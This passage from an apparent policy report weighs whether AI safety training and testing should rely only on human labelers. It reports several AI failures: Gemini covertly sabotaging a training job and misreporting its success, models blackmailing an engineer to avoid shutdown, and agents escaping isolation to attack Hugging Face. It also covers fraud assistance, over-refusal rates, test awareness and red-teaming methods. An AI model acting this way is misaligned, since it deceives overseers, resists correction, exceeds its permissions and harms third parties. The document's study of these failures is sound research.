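In automated audits, capable models often notice that they are being tested and may then behave better than usual. Human testers might face the same problem to a lesser degree. Anthropic's researchers rewrote scenarios by hand and added a model that rejects unrealistic moves by the auditor. Together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47%, and the added model accounted for more of the improvement than the rewriting did. However, the changes also led some models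 to overlook the opportunities for bad behavior that the researchers had planted.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for serious failures in longer tasks. In one scenario, a fictional team at Google DeepMind told Gemini 3.1 Pro to run a training job it had objected to. Gemini secretly replaced the job's key data with zeros, so the run finished normally but had no effect, and then reported that all had gone well. It admitted this only after the project leader asked whether the job had used the approved data.

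Gemini did something of this kind covertly in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, which puts their combined rate below about 1.5% by the 3/n rule. But each of those models had only 20 runs, so its true rate could be as high as about 14%. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would almost certainly not have appeared in 20.

Other scenarios revealed failures that would be hard to spot in any one message. In one, GPT-5.5 helped the fictional founder of a failing company send investors a misleading payout figure, wrote a reply that left out a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. Each request looked like ordinary office work, and a reviewer had to connect several documents to see the fraud.

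Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they adjusted the scenarios until some of the models failed. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output also mentioned that the scenario might be a test. The findings can still help a developer decide what to fix, and they came from people and models working together. The researchers devised the situations and read the transcripts, while the auditor model simulated the companies.

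### Reading the records

Even if people could create every test, they could not read everything that large groups of agents produce. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, though they were meant to be isolated from one another. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to work out what had happened.

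The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. At a normal reading speed of about 52 hours per million tokens, reading all the transcripts would have taken about 34 working years even if each had been only a million tokens long. The investigators instead gave most of the work to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Hiring software engineers to do the reading at $120 an hour, plus a vendor's margin, would have cost about $12 million.

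Sampling would have helped with some questions. An agent had disguised one of its actions in at least 7% of the transcripts, so a random sample of about 40 would very probably have included such a transcript. But reading those 40 would have taken one person a year, and the reader would still have had to notice the disguise. To understand how hundreds of agents had divided up the work, someone also had to trace messages from one transcript to another.

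The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, when one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, the AI reader never made clear that this was deceptive. The reader was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up about 5% of the attackers. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

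This is some of the best evidence for keeping people in charge of testing. METR believes a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but it also says the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI help. A human-only rule might exempt investigations of incidents, but the attack happened during a test, and developers now run tests with tens of thousands of agents. Without AI to read the transcripts, developers would have to run much smaller tests or leave most of the transcripts unread. Smaller tests might never have shown what agents do once hundreds of them can talk to one another.

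### What skilled testers find

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations in which Microsoft's AI red team tested a wide range of products, acting both as attackers and as ordinary users who run into problems by accident. As the products multiplied and gained new abilities, testing them entirely by hand became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a toolkit that writes variations of an attack, runs them and scores the results.

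They still think people are essential, first of all for deciding what to test, because an automated test measures harms that someone has already defined. When models became more persuasive, for example, the team had to work out what new risks that might create, and then showed that a model could power an automated telephone scam.

People also judge some results better than models do. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a judge model works well for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. It is less reliable for medicine, cybersecurity and dangerous weapons, and the team brought in experts for answers that neither they nor a model could assess. For conversations with users who are grieving or thinking of harming themselves, the team is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to define what a risky reply looks like. This work requires testers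 to read a lot of disturbing material.

Skilled testers also look beyond the model. In one operation, the team combined several handwritten attacks to extract private user data from a product. In another, they found a security hole in an outdated video component unrelated to the AI. An attacker model that only talked to the chatbot would have missed it. This advantage has probably shrunk since. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found and combined weaknesses in several computer systems without human help.

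Testing across languages is harder for both humans and models. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. All four are widely used, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say rarer languages need more study. To have a 95% chance of catching a one-in-1,000 failure in each of 100 languages, human testers would need 300,000 conversations, or 25 working years. An attacker model could hold those conversations much faster. But what counts as a threat or an insult varies between countries, and a model trained on little text in a language may not recognize one. It makes sense for local testers to define the harms and check a sample of the results while a model does most of the searching.

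Direct evidence about which failures only people find is limited. The comparison by Perez and colleagues is four years old and covers only offensive replies, and Microsoft's lessons come from its team's experience rather than an experiment. Both support using people and models together. Under a human-only rule, Microsoft could keep its testers but could not use the parts of PyRIT that rely on a model to write attacks or score answers. A tester who saw a chatbot give dangerous advice to a grieving user would then have to write and judge a hundred variations by hand to learn whether it was a fluke.

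## What would the work do to the people who label and attack?

A human-only rule would require people to read, and sometimes write, large amounts of text about violence, abuse and suicide. Similar work has left some people with nightmares, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, though there is little research on how common this is among people who label or attack language models. A careful employer could probably prevent much of the harm at a cost that is very small for a frontier developer, but judging by the industry's record, many employers would do less.

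### How much harmful text people would read

To teach a model not to encourage suicide, for example, a developer needs some answers that encourage it and some that don't, and a person or a model has to read them to tell them apart. With AI feedback, a model does most of that reading.

Suppose a fifth of the comparisons in a dataset of 1.5 million concern harmful requests. Labelers would read 300,000 such requests and 600,000 answers. Many of the answers would be polite refusals, but in 35% of the safety comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2, neither answer was safe. At that rate, at least 210,000 of the answers would be unsafe. Newer models refuse more reliably, which should lower the number, though developers also look for prompts that still get past a model's refusals.

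At two minutes per comparison, labeling the harmful part of the dataset would take 10,000 hours, or about five working years for one person. The burden on each person depends on how many people share the work.

| Labelers sharing the harmful comparisons | Comparisons each | Hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 10 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 36 | 8,333 | 278 |

Ten hours of unpleasant reading is very different from seven weeks of it. The total amount of reading also grows whenever the developer needs new labels. Five such datasets in a year would contain 3 million answers to harmful requests. Under the strict human-only rule, a single reinforcement learning run in which one prompt in ten raised a safety question would add more than 8 million answers.

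Much of this text would upset nobody. A labeler can read about breaking into a neighbor's wifi all day without distress. The danger comes from a few subjects, such as child abuse, torture, suicide and hatred of a group the labeler belongs to.

### Labeling abuse for ChatGPT

The best-documented case of safety labeling comes from Nairobi. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company whose Kenyan workers labeled them as sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that it later built into ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

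Sama divided about three dozen people into three teams, one for each subject. Three of the workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, each from about 100 to well over 1,000 words long. If the average was 300 words, 200 passages would be 60,000 words a day, about the length of a short novel. Sama told Perrigo that the real requirement was 70 passages a shift. A team of 36 could read the 600,000 answers in the example above in about four months at the workers' pace, or nearly a year at Sama's.

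All four workers said they had been mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of sexual abuse. They were entitled to counseling but said the sessions didn't help and were rare because of pressure to work faster. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time for both individual and group sessions. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. It also said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure.

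Interviews with four people who agreed to talk to a journalist can't establish how common such injuries are. Perrigo's account is more useful for understanding how the work was organized. A labeler who spent every shift on one kind of abuse, and earned commission partly for speed, had little chance to recover between passages.

### What the evidence on moderators adds

Most of the medical evidence comes from social media moderators, because many more people have done that work than have labeled abuse for chatbots. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reported that the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital had diagnosed more than 140 Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. A law firm filed the medical reports in a Nairobi court on December 4, 2024, as part of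 a lawsuit against Meta and the outsourcing company Samasource Kenya. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* lists generalized anxiety disorder and major depression among the other diagnoses.

A doctor's diagnosis is stronger evidence than an interview with a reporter. But these diagnoses are of people involved in a lawsuit, so we can't tell from them what share of all moderators fall ill. The moderators also faced strains besides the content. According to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, some had moved to Kenya for the job, and they accused the companies of imposing intrusive living arrangements and of trafficking them for forced labor.

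The courts have moved slowly. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions, human trafficking, Kenya* records that Kenya's court of appeal rejected Meta's appeals in the moderators' case and in an earlier related case in September 2024. In February 2026 the labor court postponed a ruling in the related case, delaying its progress toward trial.

Surveys can reach people who haven't sued. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 188 moderators by Spence and colleagues, in which those who saw distressing content more often also reported more distress. This is what we would expect if the content causes the harm, though a survey can't prove it. Pendse and colleagues also write that "only 93.1%" of the moderators had moderate to severe distress, but the odd wording makes the figure hard to rely on. Other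 studies they cite found intrusive thoughts, insomnia, depression, anxiety and substance abuse.

Labeling is probably easier than moderation on average, because moderators look at images and videos of real people being hurt, sometimes thousands a day, whereas labelers mostly read text, much of it written by a model. An experiment by Slater and colleagues, which Pendse and colleagues describe, gives some idea of how much this matters. Participants who had to give electric shocks to a virtual student whenever she made a mistake showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew she wasn't real. When she communicated only through text, their stress was weaker but still above normal.

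Stress during an experiment is much less serious than PTSD, so this supports only the modest conclusion that text is easier to bear than pictures, and that knowing something is artificial doesn't make a person indifferent to it. The advantage of working with text is also shrinking, because developers need labels for models that produce images and video. Labelers also have to read more closely than moderators who only decide whether to remove a post. When both answers are harmful, choosing the less harmful one may mean reading each twice.

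### Playing the attacker

Unlike labelers, who judge the text they are shown, red-teamers have to invent harmful material themselves. Someone testing whether a chatbot will help a stalker must think about what a stalker wants and how he would ask for it, then keep trying until they succeed in getting the chatbot to produce something horrible.

Pendse and colleagues argue that this active role carries its own risks. One is moral injury, the guilt and shame people can feel after doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates their deepest beliefs. Most of their evidence comes from other occupations. American veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence the veterans had seen. Some actors who played depressed or seriously ill patients for medical trainees began to have the symptoms themselves.

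These comparisons are weaker than they appear. Soldiers may kill people, while red-teamers know that their target is a program and that they are attacking it to make it safer. An actor tries to feel what the character feels, which a red-teamer may not need to do.

There is some direct evidence, however. Pendse and colleagues write that red-teamers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues reported guilt, nightmares, poor sleep and constant watchfulness. They felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. One content worker called the work "scarring their brain for money".

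Anthropic's crowdworkers, who wrote the almost 39,000 attacks described earlier, generally felt positive about the task. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The crowdworkers attacked in short conversations and could presumably stop if they disliked it, so the roughly 50 people who wrote most of the attacks may have been those who minded least. Professional red-teamers may find it harder to leave. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical work on the psychological effects of red-teaming, and a few interviews aren't enough to show how large the risk is.

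The risk also depends on the subject. A tester who hides instructions in an email to make an AI assistant leak files is solving a technical puzzle and probably enjoys it. For the worst subjects, automated red-teaming can spare people most of the exposure. Without a judge model, people would have had to read every reply in DeepMind's 500,000-question experiment to find the offensive ones.

### Lawsuits by American labelers

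In January 2025, six contractors sued Scale AI, a large data-labeling company, over psychological harm from work on its Outlier platform. According to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, one plaintiff says she had to search for disturbing images and write matching prompts. For the sex crimes category, she found a picture of a woman tied with rope, and her instructions were to ask the AI how to hurt the woman. Another plaintiff says she answered messages from real people who wanted to kill themselves.

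The plaintiffs in *Schuster v. Scale AI* allege that the company didn't warn them about the work, ignored requests for a therapist and retaliated against people who complained. They report nightmares, insomnia, depression, anxiety and PTSD. *Tasked with Troubling Content*, an undated note from Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, adds that some of them describe hours-long conversations with an AI that kept asking follow-up questions about traumatic scenarios. The case was still before a federal court in California when the firm wrote the note. The claims remain allegations, but a human-only rule would require more of the kind of work they describe, including inventing harmful prompts.

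Other American cases concern pay. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had wrongly treated its labelers as independent contractors, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes a similar suit that the firm filed against Surge AI on workers' behalf in May 2025. Some of them told the firm that they had seen deeply disturbing content without any support.

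Employment status affects workers' health as well as their wages, because contractors often have no health insurance or sick pay through their work. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers, lists a lack of mental health protections alongside low wages, time pressure and unpaid training. Companies can also use contracts to try to keep complaints out of court. Courthouse News reported on a TikTok moderator who sued over the risk to her mental health after signing an agreement with an outsourcing company to arbitrate disputes. TikTok argued that her case should go to an arbitrator.

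### Child sexual abuse material

Testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse images raises a legal problem as well as a psychological one, because a tester who succeeds has created an illegal image. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that British law prohibits creating or possessing such material in any context, and says most companies have therefore relied on indirect and imperfect methods. For example, a developer might check that a model refuses a request without finding out what it would produce if someone got around the refusal. Using an attacker model wouldn't avoid the problem, since the image would be just as illegal.

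In November 2025 the UK government announced a plan to let ministers authorize AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to carry out such tests (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) extended the proposal to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and AI advice on grooming children. Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote that without such tests developers couldn't tell when their safeguards failed.

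The measure became law on April 29, 2026, but it doesn't authorize anyone by itself. The UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes it as a power for the Secretary of State to permit testing. Regulations using this power need Parliament's approval, according to UK government notes on the amendments. Most provisions of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also take effect only on dates that ministers choose, and only some were in force by July, according to law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). AISI planned to help design the testing conditions, including safeguards against leaks and protection for the researchers' wellbeing.

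American federal law also makes it a crime to produce or knowingly possess sexually explicit images of children, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from real ones. As of 2025, it had no general exception for testing AI models, so American developers faced much the same difficulty.

If authorized testing begins, a human-only rule would require people to look at the images a model generates. British border officers already have software that compares the files on a traveler's device with a database of known abuse images and alerts them to a match without displaying the image. But a newly generated image matches nothing in the database, so either a trained classifier or a person has to judge it. This is probably the strongest case for an exemption, since few supporters of the rule would want people to look at such images when a classifier could judge them.

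### What protection would involve

Blurring an image can help when a labeler can judge it from its outline, but it doesn't help with text, which labelers have to read. For text, a developer could let labelers stop reading once an answer is plainly harmful, and reject both answers when neither is acceptable. The developer would lose some information about which answer was worse, but labelers would read less of the most disturbing material.

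Rotation and exposure limits are more promising. If harmful requests make up a fifth of a dataset and every labeler gets the same mixture, each will spend about an hour and a half of an eight-hour day on them. None of Sama's three teams had a mixture close to that.

Rotation spreads the same amount of harmful reading across more people. Whether this helps depends on how the harm builds up. If every passage adds the same risk, rotation only moves the harm from a few people to many. If people can cope with a little each day and recover overnight, it could prevent most of the harm. Pendse and colleagues borrow a comparison from conflict photographers, who treat traumatic material like radiation and watch their dose. The comparison is sensible, but nobody knows what a safe dose would be, and it surely varies from person to person, so labelers would need a way to opt out. Rotation would also require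 the developer to train more people in its most difficult safety instructions.

Pendse and colleagues also recommend practices from the theater. After playing a disturbing role, actors talk about it with colleagues and do something to mark their return to ordinary life. Red-teamers could use a separate computer account for their attacks and meet afterward to discuss how the work felt. Confidentiality agreements usually cover the weaknesses red-teamers find, but may leave them free to talk about their feelings with testers at other companies. These practices cost little, but the evidence for them comes from other professions, not from trials with red-teamers.

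Counseling only helps if workers have time for it, and the complaint at Sama was that they didn't. Suppose a developer pays labelers $45 an hour through a vendor that adds its usual margin. The 10,000 hours of harmful comparisons would cost $675,000. If labelers also got a paid hour with a $150-an-hour therapist for every four hours of that work, the developer would spend about $540,000 more. The total of about $1.2 million is roughly ten minutes of Anthropic's recent revenue.

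OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Perrigo reported that the labelers took home between $1.32 and $2 of that. Sama said they took home up to $3.74, and that the rest covered costs such as offices, benefits and supervisors. Ten thousand hours at OpenAI's rate would cost $125,000. Choosing the cheaper arrangement would save a developer about $1.1 million per dataset, which is trivial for a frontier company but might tempt a vendor competing on price.

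Higher pay doesn't prevent nightmares, but it helps workers afford to quit. The way a company structures pay can also pressure them to keep handling disturbing material. Sama's junior labelers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, so a worker who asked for different material would have risked losing more than a quarter of that income. Paying the same rate for every subject would remove this pressure, though fewer people might then volunteer for the worst material.

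Protecting labelers may also protect the quality of their labels. According to studies cited by Pendse and colleagues, moderators often become desensitized to what they see, and some come to share the fringe opinions they review. A labeler who has read thousands of threats might begin to treat a mild one as acceptable, and a reward model would learn that standard. Exposure could also make labelers stricter, since people in the *PluriHarms* study who had seen more abuse online rated prompts as more harmful.

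### Would the workers prefer automation?

People who do this work don't necessarily want to lose it. In February 2022, Sama began collecting images for OpenAI, some of them illegal, and within weeks Sama canceled all its work for the company. Most of the labelers moved to projects that paid less, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they didn't want to expose staff to such content again, the staff replied that the work was how they provided for their families.

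Workers' organizations have mostly asked for better conditions. In May 2023, more than 150 people working for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union to defend their rights and improve their working conditions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* page on the moderators' lawsuit. The Data Labelers Association is fighting low pay in Kenya (Koebler, 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). A human-only rule would give both groups more work to bargain over and perhaps more power, since developers could no longer threaten to replace them with a judge model.

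But few of the new jobs would come from the most harmful material. In the example dataset, it accounts for five of the 25 working years. If the rule let models label that fifth, labelers would keep the other 20 years of work and avoid nearly all the trauma. However, supporters of the rule may care most about having humans judge that material.

People would still do some of the work if AI feedback were allowed. For *Constitutional AI*, they wrote tens of thousands of prompts meant to provoke harm, though the AI labels spared them from reading roughly 366,000 answers. People also have to check the judge model, but reading a random 1% of the 300,000 harmful comparisons would take 100 hours, a small fraction of the exposure under a human-only rule.

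Automation can still make the remaining jobs worse. Suppose a model labels the easiest 90% of the harmful comparisons and sends the rest to people. Their total exposure falls from 10,000 hours to 1,000, but those hours may contain the most graphic and ambiguous cases, with no ordinary ones in between. A developer could split the hours among 100 labelers, at ten hours each, and give them other work for the rest of their time. Training a few specialists instead would be cheaper, but each might spend months reading only these cases.

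## Are models trained with AI feedback safer than models trained with human feedback?

In experiments that compared AI and human feedback directly, AI feedback usually produced models that were at least as safe and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The main exception is an OpenAI experiment in which the model trained on human labels gave fewer unsafe answers but refused far more harmless requests. These experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and tested chatbots, not agents. More recent work at Anthropic suggests that training on AI-written material makes agents behave much better, though it doesn't test whether people could have written the material just as well.

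### Constitutional AI and human feedback

Bai and colleagues compared models with 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, by having crowdworkers talk to two models at once and pick the better answer at each turn. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At any given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human labels. They were also almost never evasive, whereas the human-trained model often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that".

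This test was biased toward AI feedback. Anthropic collected its human labels when its workers still rewarded evasive answers, but the workers who judged the finished models had new instructions to prefer answers that explained the problem. The human-trained model was therefore judged by a different standard from the one it had learned.

The two kinds of model also differed before reinforcement learning began, because the AI-feedback models had already learned from their own revised answers, while the human-feedback models had only been pretrained. The experiment therefore compared two entire training methods and can't isolate the effect of the labels. Both methods also used human labels for helpfulness.

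Anthropic's ability to apply its new standard to every AI label at once is a more likely explanation for the result than better judgment by the AI. On 438 test questions about which of two answers was better, the AI judges were only approaching the accuracy of a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

### The same answers with two sets of labels

Google's experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* comes closer to a fair test. The researchers took pairs of answers that Anthropic had published with human labels and had a large PaLM 2 model label the same kind of data. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train the smallest PaLM 2 model.

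People rated individual answers as harmless or harmful. Before reinforcement learning, 64% of the model's answers were harmless. Human feedback raised this to 76% and AI feedback to 88%, so the AI-trained model gave half as many harmful answers as the human-trained one. When judging helpfulness, people preferred the AI-trained model to the human-trained one 52% of the time, which is not significantly different from half.

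But the researchers trained separate models for harmlessness and helpfulness, and a refusal counts as a harmless answer. A model that refused everything would have scored 100% on the harmlessness test, so some of the advantage could come from extra refusals. The human labels were also fairly poor, since they came from the early crowdworkers who often disagreed with Anthropic's own researchers. Better-trained labelers might have narrowed the gap.

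The researchers also tried combining human and AI labels, and saw no improvement over human labels alone. This is evidence against the view that a human-only rule would do harm mainly by banning such combinations, though the researchers thought other ways of combining the labels might work better.

A model can also score each answer directly during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. In one experiment, people preferred summaries from a system trained this way 60% of the time over summaries from one trained with a reward model based on the same small model's labels. A human-only rule would bar this method.

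### A better-trained human team

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) tested human feedback under more favorable conditions. OpenAI's labelers knew the company's safety policies and had spent several months labeling similar prompts. For about 6,700 conversations, they generated four answers to each prompt, scored them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer.

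The competing method asked a grader model many narrow questions about each answer instead of one broad question about its quality. Does the answer refuse? Does it apologize? Does it criticize the user? The grader gave a probability for each, and a simple formula added them to the usual reward:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a number taken from the grader's probabilities, and each w is its weight. For requests the model should refuse, the researchers chose weights that ranked polite refusals above judgmental ones, and both above harmful answers. They needed to label only 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. People supplied the comparisons used for the helpfulness reward.

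The models were about the size of GPT-4. Research team members who knew the policies well judged the answers without knowing which model produced them.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness training | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

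The combined score, called F1, is 2ab / (a + b), where a and b are the two percentages. It treats an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, even though helping someone build a bomb is much worse than refusing to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

Which method is better depends on how heavily unsafe answers are weighted against needless refusals. By these figures, if the models received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look suspicious, rule-based rewards would produce about 2.7 more unsafe answers than human labels, but 12.3 fewer needless refusals. Human labels would then be the better choice if an unsafe answer were more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. If harmless requests outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one, that threshold would rise to about 45 times. The AI method may well be better for questions about a neighbor's wifi,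 while the human-trained model is probably safer for questions about biological weapons.

The human-trained model also appeared safer on real users' prompts. On 790 prompts asking for unsafe content, Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, flagged 1.2% of its answers and 4.8% of the rule-trained model's.

The extra refusals may have come from gaps in the training data rather than from human judgment. Mu and colleagues' first model trained on the human labels refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation, because the labels included too few low-scored examples of bad refusals. The researchers fixed the data and retrained. More fixes might have reduced the remaining refusals, but each would have taken time.

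A developer could also have people answer the narrow questions. DeepMind did something similar for its Sparrow chatbot, collecting more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations and training a reward model to detect broken rules. The human-only requirement would permit that, but it would prohibit adding the AI-graded rules to an overcautious reward model trained on human labels, which OpenAI found also cut needless refusals by 16%.

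The largest grader answered the narrow questions correctly 94% of the time, compared with 44% for the smallest. Models trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe as those trained with smaller ones. Today's grader models are much more capable than the ones OpenAI used, so AI feedback has probably improved more since 2024 than human feedback has.

### When training pleases the judge

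A weak judge can make a model worse. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Tencent in which ChatGPT labeled the answers used to train a 13-billion-parameter model in Chinese and English. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 58% of the time, but the share of answers that met the basic requirements of the request fell from 62.9% to 58.3%, and to 54.6% with further training.

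The new answers were longer and better presented but contained more mistakes. ChatGPT had rewarded style because it often failed to identify the correct answer. Its choices matched human checkers' choices 56% of the time on math problems and only 48% on multiple-choice questions, no better than chance. The trained model's average score on four standard tests dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, even though its reward was still rising.

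The researchers fixed much of this by comparing final answers with known correct ones and asking ChatGPT to judge the reasoning only when the final answers were right. They also had GPT-4 check the model's replies to 14,000 risky prompts, and it found about 1,000 prompts that drew harmful answers. The model then wrote harmless replies to those prompts, and the researchers trained it to prefer them. The share of satisfactory answers rose to 65%. On the safety prompts it reached 100%, up from 95% with plain AI feedback and 90% before either method was used. There were only 20 safety prompts, so each of these gains came from one more satisfactory answer.

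This experiment didn't include a model trained on human labels, so it can't show that people would have done better. A human-only rule would also often allow the most important fix, since an ordinary program can check many multiple-choice and math answers against a key.

Bai and colleagues saw a similar problem in safety training. A model trained for too long on AI feedback became harsh toward users or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. The judge scored reassurance highly, so the model learned to give it even where it didn't fit. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did using many principles instead of one.

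### Training agents with AI-written examples

The experiments so far tested what a chatbot would say. Developers now also need to know what an agent will do when it has access to email, files and other tools. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this behavior in Claude 4 largely to gaps in its safety training. Nearly all of the harmlessness training tasks were conversations in which the model had no tools. Either human or AI labelers could have left this gap, because it concerns which situations the training covered.

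Anthropic first tried training on situations much like the test. Claude wrote scenarios that gave an AI a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competitor. A judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. Training on these reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts with Anthropic's existing reward model worked even worse, probably because it was a poor guide to how an agent should behave.

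Misbehavior fell to about 3% when the example answers explained why the AI wouldn't take the unethical option, and to about 1% with a larger dataset. But direct training on test-like scenarios didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Such training can be dangerous because it makes a model look safe on the test that would otherwise have revealed the problem.

In the best dataset, which was quite unlike the test, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude drafted and improved each dilemma, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the effect of 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios and did better on the separate audits. Without the final rewrite, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

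Anthropic also trained models on AI-written documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

The human-only rule would bar the advice dataset, because Claude wrote the answers for another model to imitate. The stories and documents are a harder case because they aren't answers to anyone. The strict version of the rule would clearly bar them, and a drafter of the ordinary version would probably want to bar them too, because otherwise a developer could get around the rule by rewriting example answers as stories.

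People could write this material instead. The table assumes that they write 500 words an hour and earn $45 an hour through a vendor with the usual margin.

| AI-written material | Tokens | Hours to write by hand | Cost by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 4,500 | $300,000 |
| Stories about AIs behaving well | 30 million | 45,000 | $3 million |
| Scenarios resembling the test | 85 million | 128,000 | $8.6 million |

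A frontier developer could easily afford the most useful dataset, even if it paid expert writers several times as much. Finding out which dataset to write would be harder. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of their datasets was one of the most important parts of the work. With human writers, each variant would take weeks, and most would turn out useless. The human-only rule would therefore do less harm to a developer copying a known method than to one looking for a new method.

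Some of the improvements would still be fully possible under a human-only rule. Adding tool descriptions to existing training conversations, and varying the instructions at the start of each, made models improve faster on the blackmail tests. None of the tasks required the tools, and people could easily write the descriptions.

### Does the training carry over?

A method that stops blackmail in a fictional company may have little effect in other situations. Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These failures happened after Anthropic adopted the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, which it has used in every production model since Claude Opus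 4.5.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more direct negative result. The researchers trained models on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the models' final training. Documents about bad behavior made models behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the models learned to reason. On realistic chat and agent tests, the two kinds of model scored about the same.

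Anthropic, by contrast, found that the benefits of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The results may differ because the companies used different models and documents. Another possible reason is that Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks were aimed at harmlessness, which would tend to reinforce the same lessons, whereas training on mathematics or programming might have weakened them. According to Anthropic's summary of a separate May 2026 study, *Model Spec Midtraining*, teaching models the content of their specification improves how later alignment training generalizes.

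Lynch and colleagues later found other failures in frontier agents, including deliberate mislabeling of data, in addition to the sabotage and fraud described earlier. These failures are a reason to doubt that current training is sufficient, but they aren't evidence that human labels would work better. A person who labels only familiar situations leaves the same gaps as a model that does so. If anything, poor generalization makes varied training data more valuable, and such data is expensive for people to produce.

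AI may also be better than people at devising the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and data to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and obedience to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't optimized for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced weaker methods. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

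These problems all had public tests that the agents could use to measure progress. The result is weak evidence about harms that nobody knows how to measure, where human judgment may matter more. It also does not compare human and AI labels. But a human-only rule would prevent developers from using any examples that such agents wrote, and a wider ban on AI improving AI could forbid the research.

### Traits hidden in model-written data

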